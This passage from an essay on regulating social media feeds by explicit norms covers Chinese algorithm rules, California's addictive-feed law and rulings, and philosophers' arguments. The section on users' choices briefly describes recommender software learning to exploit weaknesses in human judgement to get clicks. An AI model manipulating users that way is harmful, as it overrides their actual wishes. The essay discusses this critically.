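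These rules are based on the idea that a feed always promotes some values, so the state should decide which. The first claim resembles the philosophical case against neutral rankings, but the second doesn't follow from it, because users, companies or independent bodies could choose the values instead. The rules also give officials wide discretion because they don't define "mainstream", so a company has to infer its meaning from what officials praise and punish. A post about a factory's unpaid wages might be accurate and useful, but it is unlikely to count as "positive energy".

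The regulator enforces the rules largely through registration and campaigns. Companies must file details of any algorithms that can influence public opinion, and in August 2022 the regulator published a first list of 30, including algorithms from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. From November 2024 to February 2025 it ran a campaign against manipulated trending lists and "information cocoons", the Chinese counterpart of rabbit holes. Fines are small, between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), but officials can also summon managers and suspend a service's updates.

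In September 2025 the regulator disciplined Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app, and the social network Weibo for letting celebrity gossip fill their trending lists. It cited their duty to manage content, which is broader than the 2022 rules, and held them responsible for the lists even though users' interest had presumably helped put the gossip there. It is unclear how much ordinary people's feeds have changed, because the public filings describe the algorithms only in general terms.

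### California's law and the "mirror" ruling

In the United States, the First Amendment restricts the government's power to regulate speech. If a feed expresses a company's views, a law that regulates how the company ranks posts may be unconstitutional.

In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back without deciding whether either law was valid, because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform is engaging in expression, much as newspaper editors are, when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own content standards. In a footnote, she said the court was not addressing feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online".

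California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, known as SB 976, forbids platforms to give minors feeds built from their past behaviour without verifiable parental consent. By default, it turns personalisation off and limits such feeds to an hour a day, and only a parent can change these settings. TikTok already had a default one-hour limit for minors in Europe, but the European Commission complained that users could easily dismiss its time-management tools. The California law exempts posts a minor has expressly asked for, such as those from accounts they follow, so lawmakers there, like the Commission, gave stated wishes priority over inferred ones.

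NetChoice, a trade association that includes Google, Meta and X, failed to block California's ban on addictive feeds (EPIC, *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*, 2025). The appeals court reasoned that whether an algorithm is expressive depends on the facts about each platform, so Meta, TikTok and Google sued separately.

On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block California's "addictive feed" law for Google, TikTok and Meta either. He wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" (Stanciuc, 2026, *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*). A platform recommends cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good. Davila said the companies were "merely relying on predictive modelling"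 (Swift, 2026, *Google, TikTok, Meta lose bid to block California 'addictive feed' law*). A decision to ban videos about self-harm is different because it carries a "moral valence".

The ruling falls within the question that Kagan left open, and Davila may well be right that such a feed conveys no message. But a company can set a standard without expressing an opinion, as a lift's owner does by fixing its maximum load. Ranking by viewing time sets such a standard, even if the directors have no opinion about the videos. It can also misrepresent what a user likes. If the girl likes football as much as dieting but watches football videos for half as long, a feed that ranks by viewing time will show her mostly dieting videos.

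Most real feeds combine the two activities that Davila separated. X's software, for example, removes gore and also predicts clicks. Under his distinction, a platform that moved hostile posts down because it considered hostility bad would be applying a content standard, so it would probably get more protection under Moody than a platform that followed engagement. This might encourage companies to build stated values into their rankings, but it could also lead them to add a few token values as a legal defence.

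The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), which supported California in court, welcomed the ruling and described engagement features as a harmful choice that companies make regardless of content. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, objects that the ruling harms platforms' free-speech rights and makes it harder for minors to find lawful content they enjoy. His second point does not depend on whether the feed is expressive. A lonely teenager may not know whom to follow and may depend on recommendations to find others with the same illness or hobby. Parental consent is little help if the teenager doesn't want to explain to a parent why the feed matters.

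Davila decided only that the companies were unlikely to win, so the law's constitutionality is still undecided. Later in August he refused to suspend the disputed provisions while the companies appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

### The Los Angeles verdict

American courts can also impose norms after somebody has been harmed. In March 2026 a Los Angeles court held Meta and Google liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. and awarded $6 million, according to 张 (2026), in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*. She had accused Instagram, Facebook and YouTube of addicting her as a child. The court heard that as a teenager she had sometimes spent up to 16 hours a day on social media. She testified that beauty filters and recommended posts had made her more insecure about her appearance, and that she later developed body dysmorphia and depression.

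Her case was about how the companies had designed their services, not about particular posts, which mattered because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users publish. The verdict held the companies responsible for their designs. This is compatible with Davila's ruling that a feed doesn't convey a message, because a company can be liable for a design that expresses nothing, as a carmaker is for faulty brakes.

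The verdict decided one person's case and does not bind other courts, so some commentators read a lot into it when they concluded that platforms can no longer excuse themselves by calling technology neutral. But platforms may have to pay far more than $6 million. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a lawsuit in which most US states had accused it of deliberately designing addictive features and concealing its research on the harm.

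Damages are an imprecise way to set a norm for a ranking. The Commission has told TikTok to stop counting viewing time, whereas an award of $6 million gives Meta's engineers a reason to change something without specifying whether to start with the filters, the scrolling or the weights.

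## Arguments for and against governing these systems by explicit norms

Philosophers, engineers and companies disagree about whether explicit norms are a good way to govern feeds, search engines and home assistants. With a stated norm, unlike an award of damages, engineers would know beforehand what to build, and everyone else would have a standard to hold them to.

Suppose a joke about people who stammer spreads on a social network. It breaks no law. Thousands of people like it, so the feed shows it to many more, and customers begin repeating it to a supermarket cashier who stammers and has never had an account on the network.

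### The argument and who rejects it

The argument for explicit norms has four premises and a conclusion:

1. These systems already favour some kinds of conduct over others.
2. People cannot contest a standard, or check whether a system meets it, if nobody has stated it.
3. The systems affect people who never chose to use them.
4. Anyone who applies a standard to people who did not choose it owes them a way to contest it and check it.
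5. Therefore, those who run the systems should state their standards, and others should hold the systems to them.

Without premise 4, the others would only describe the situation.

Defenders of neutrality deny premise 1, that the systems favour anything. Some people want to make it false by listing posts chronologically. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, the philosopher Seth Lazar grants that this has a real advantage, because nobody has to rule that one person's post is better than another's, which would put the judge above everyone else. But he thinks the drawbacks outweigh it, because readers must do all the sorting themselves and the company still makes value judgements in the rest of its design, such as whether people may post anonymously. Stray and colleagues note that such feeds favour recent posts and let spam through.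 They also favour people who post very often.

Premise 2 is too strong. Milli and colleagues measured the anger in Twitter's feed although Twitter had stated no standard about anger, and people can object to an effect without knowing what produced it. But they can't find out whether the company regards the effect as a mistake. If the cashier complained, the company could reply that the feed was working as intended or that it was looking into a fault, and he couldn't tell whether that was true.

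People who see a feed as an ordinary product think premise 3 is false or unimportant, since anyone who dislikes the product can leave. Companies that regard ranking as their own speech can reject premise 4 on the grounds that a newspaper doesn't owe anyone a written account of how it chooses its front page. But anyone can look at a newspaper's front page and complain about it, whereas each reader of a feed sees a different one. The comparison therefore supports letting companies choose their standards more than it supports letting them keep those standards secret.

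Other critics could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because stating norms may do enough harm to outweigh the reasons for stating them. Most of the objections below are of this kind.

### People who never chose the system

The cashier's case is a problem for the idea that people can simply leave, because he had already declined the product and the joke still reached him.

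Milano, Taddeo and Floridi reviewed 37 works in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges* and found that most judge a recommender system by its effects on the person who receives the recommendations. They want researchers to also consider the companies that provide the systems and society at large, including third parties such as a friend for whom the user is choosing a present.

Milano and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when an interest goes unstated. An online shop may recommend unpopular goods so that it isn't left with them. If engineers treat this as a "bias" added to an otherwise accurate system, they obscure the conflict between the customer's interest and the shop's, which may be legitimate. Once somebody states the shop's interest, people can discuss how much it should count. Milano and colleagues hold that "any nudging embeds values", and that designers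 cannot improve a system while nobody knows whose values it embeds.

Lazar makes the stronger claim that platforms govern. He defines governing as making, implementing and enforcing the norms of a community, and in *Lecture II* (2024) he argues that platforms do this through their design, ranking and moderation. He does not think that users' consent gives platforms the right to govern. Someone who leaves a network that everybody else uses loses the forum without gaining another, and her departure does nothing about the abuse that spreads from it. And because public debate belongs to the whole public, the people who consent cannot settle its terms for those who don't. Companies also cannot excuse themselves by blaming their users, just as a government that has robbed nobody must still protect people from robbers.

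Lazar also argues that prohibitions are not enough. A company that stops ranking by engagement has to rank by something else, and it needs a positive aim to choose what. An aim also helps when remedies conflict. For example, hiding strangers' replies may protect people from abuse, but it also hides corrections of false claims. One aim he proposes is "civic robustness", people's capacity to find one another and respond to a power they are subject to. A feed designed with this aim might help people who stammer find each other and answer the joke together, which a filter could not do.

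### Whether users' own choices should decide

Persuasion's *Attention is power* argues that feeds should serve their users instead of maximising engagement for advertisers, and calls for "freedom of attention". One might conclude that users' choices should determine what a feed shows, and that nobody else's norms are needed.

The difficulty is finding out what people want. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) describes a recommender as software whose reward depends on what its user does. It can get a click through a fair trade that benefits both sides, with a misleading headline, or by exploiting a common weakness in human judgement. The click looks the same in each case, so the software may learn what people "cannot resist" instead of what they want.

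Burr and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which researchers trained a program to predict, from headlines and short descriptions, which stories a news site's readers would click on. When they used the model of BBC readers to rank 33 news outlets, the Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Sun came out above the BBC, even though these people were reading the BBC. They may click on tabloid stories they would never go looking for, or headlines may be only one reason to choose a news source, and the program had no data on the others, such as trust. In either case, a feed that relied on clicks would get these readers' preferences wrong.

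Norms could protect users' autonomy if they forbade the right conduct. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, distinguish the ability to govern oneself from the right to be treated as someone who can. An experienced user who sees through a misleading advertisement keeps her ability, but the website has still violated her right. This suggests a norm against trying to mislead people, which would be easier to enforce than a norm against succeeding, because an inspector can identify a misleading advertisement without establishing what went on in anyone's mind. A norm against all influence would be unworkable because, as Bonicalzi and colleagues point out, other people and circumstances influence everyone's choices. They add that a good recommender can support autonomy by filtering out many irrelevant options.

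Companies could instead give users more settings. Milano and colleagues object that this shifts responsibility to people who may lack the time or skill to protect themselves, and that a filter can reveal what distresses the person who turns it on. Stray and colleagues report that most controls are only ever used by a few percent of users. User settings also would not protect the cashier from his customers.

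A defender of choice could answer that people should state what they want, as they do with the sliders in value-based ranking. This is a good answer to the problem with relying on clicks, but it still accepts explicit norms, which the user sets.

### What respect requires in a particular home

One argument against explicit norms is that respect seems to depend on too many particulars for any list of rules to capture. A family might tell its home assistant never to contradict an older person in front of others. One evening, the grandfather says he hasn't taken his heart pills and reaches for them, but the assistant has a record that he has already taken them. The family can add an exception for danger. The following week, he tells a guest that the last bus leaves at eleven, when it leaves at ten, and the family has to decide whether a missed bus counts as danger. The Oxford interviews with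 the makers of home assistants also suggest that a device can offend people without malfunctioning.

The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, offers a partial answer in its guide to ethical design. It advises designers to identify the norms of the specific community in which a device will work, build those norms in, and then check that the device follows them. It rejects both a universal list of norms and complete tailoring to each individual. Norms vary even within one nursing home, so designers should include those of vulnerable residents as well as those of the dominant group. Designers should also expect to revise the norms, and the device should ask for guidance when it is too uncertain.

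Designers cannot simply copy the norms people follow with one another. *A/IS culture and context*, which reproduces parts of the guide, gives the example of a robot worker, which people may expect to work without breaks even though they would not expect this of a human. Similarly, a family may accept an aunt correcting the grandfather but resent the same correction from a home assistant.

This advice reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. A robot can't follow even "do not stand too close", one of the IEEE's examples, without a specified distance, and the right distance for a nurse is wrong for a stranger. But this objection doesn't justify leaving norms unstated, because the maker's default would then decide, for every home, whether the assistant speaks or stays silent when the grandfather reaches for his pills. A family could also state a broad norm, such as "don't embarrass people unless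 silence would put someone at risk", and let a language model apply it. The model will sometimes misjudge the situation, but the family will at least be able to explain what it got wrong.

### Disagreement, imposition and gaming

Most people favour a broad value such as respect, but that agreement tends to break down once someone specifies what it forbids. Stray and colleagues compiled a list of 31 values for recommender systems, partly through a workshop of about 40 people, nearly all of them based in the United States. To offset this, Stray and colleagues drew on African and feminist ethics, and they do not claim that the list is universal. Some of the values conflict, such as free expression and safety. Others are hard to turn into software. Stray and colleagues suggested the United Nations' Human Development Index as a measure of "progress", for example, but knew of no design that would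 promote it. One of the eight open problems they list is the lack of an agreed process for setting priorities among values.

Lazar responds to disagreement by drawing on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which benefit people whatever else they want from life. He argues that people on the left and the right alike benefit from being able to learn what is true, act together and talk without abuse. He concedes that they will still dispute what counts as deceptive or manipulative, and thinks that democratic authorisation has to make up for the lack of agreement. Agreeing on primary goods would not settle the cashier's case, because the joke's fans may sincerely oppose abuse and deny that the joke is abusive. But people disagree just as much when nobody states a norm, and what the feed shows then depends on the number of likes.

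A second worry is that governments or companies will use stated norms to impose their own values. Milano and colleagues warn that a government could use an "ethical filter" to keep citizens from politically sensitive material, and China already requires feeds to promote "mainstream" values. Lazar thinks that states are often the biggest threat to justice in communication, and that platforms can sometimes protect people's freedom against them. This worry is a stronger objection to enforcing norms than to publishing them. A government can pressure a company in private, and publication makes the result easier to see. Stray and colleagues describe proposals for a public change log, in which a company would record what it changed in its ranking, why, and on what evidence. A log would not prevent a government from ordering a change, but the company would have to record the order, leave it out or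 lie about it.

Stating a target also encourages people to game it. If a platform announces that it will demote insults, authors can mock people who stammer by repeating a few letters, without using an insulting word. But people game unstated targets too, as publishers did when they wrote misleading headlines to attract clicks. The more important distinction is whether the company has stated a norm or only a measure. Exploiting a score based on clicks breaks no rule, but someone who evades a word filter has still violated a norm against mocking people for a disability, and a human reviewer can act on that. A company can therefore publish its norm while keeping its detection software private, though outsiders would then need an auditor to check that the software follows the norm.

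Burr and colleagues discuss a technical remedy called inverse reward design. In this approach, the software treats its stated target as incomplete evidence of what people want, and acts more cautiously in situations its designers did not anticipate. Burr and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because people's behaviour may reveal their weaknesses as easily as their goals.

### Who should decide about a demeaning post

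The joke about stammering is popular, lawful and demeaning, but most people who spread it have done very little wrong. Lazar offers two thought experiments about harms of this kind. In one, a man will drown if his tank holds more than 700 litres of water, and a thousand people each press a button that adds one litre. In the other, each button has a one in a thousand chance of flooding the tank. If everyone presses, he has about a 63% chance of drowning (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

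One like on a joke about a cashier means little, but thousands show him what people think of him. Showing the joke to more people also creates a risk, because any viewer might repeat it at his till. Banning somebody for a single like would be disproportionate. But the platform enables these small contributions to add up, so Lazar thinks it should reduce how widely such posts spread instead of banning the people involved. The joke's author could still tell it. Lazar thinks the author has a stronger right to speak without interference than to have a platform help him find an audience.

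Others might prefer to remove the joke or leave it alone, so the outcome depends on who sets the norm:

| Who sets the norm | What might happen to the joke | What say the cashier has |
|---|---|---|
| Company | The feed stops recommending it to strangers, unless this costs too much engagement | He can complain as an outsider |
| User | People who dislike mockery hide it, and everyone else sees it | None, because he has no account |
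| Community | A comedy group keeps it, and a group for people who stammer removes it | A say only in groups he belongs to |
| Legislature | The company has to publish a rule on demeaning posts and follow it | One vote, like any other citizen |
| Citizens' panel | The feed does not recommend jokes that mock people for a disability | A seat or a hearing, if the organisers look beyond users |

The company has to apply the norm, whoever writes it. Lazar objects to letting the company also write it, because a private business that profits from attention would then decide what deserves attention. The problem with leaving the matter to users is that targets of abuse then have to block it themselves.

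Following the community's norms works well against one person with unusual views. In the IEEE's example, a user wants his device to use derogatory language about certain social groups, and the community's norms override his wishes. This approach works less well for the joke, because a survey of the network might find that most people consider it harmless. The IEEE insists that human rights limit which norms designers may build in, and that vulnerable groups must be considered. *A/IS culture and context* adds that some communities may have to be persuaded to give up racist or sexist practices. It also says that conflicts between communities and manufacturers may need new democratic processes, but the guide does not describe these in detail.

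A legislature can claim to represent everyone, including people without accounts, but it also has the most power to suppress lawful speech. *First Amendment Governance* quotes the US Supreme Court's statement in *Moody* that a "well-functioning sphere of expression" is critically important. But *Moody* also treats moderation as expression, so an American law ordering feeds to demote a joke would probably fail. A law requiring companies to publish their own standards would interfere less, though companies might challenge that too.

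Citizens' panels are the least tested option. The IEEE suggests that a representative panel could decide whether a system should adopt a new norm. Stray and colleagues mention "user juries" but consider them underdeveloped for recommender systems. A jury made up only of users would exclude the cashier. Drawing members at random from the whole public might not help much. If one adult in a hundred stammers, a random panel of fifty has about a 60% chance of including nobody who does, so the organisers would have to invite people who stammer to speak.

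It may be best to divide the work. A legislature could require large platforms to publish a norm on demeaning posts, a panel could write it after hearing from people like the cashier, and the company could apply it and report the results. Users could still choose stricter filters. The panel would also need to hear from comedians, since one who stammers might tell the same joke about himself.
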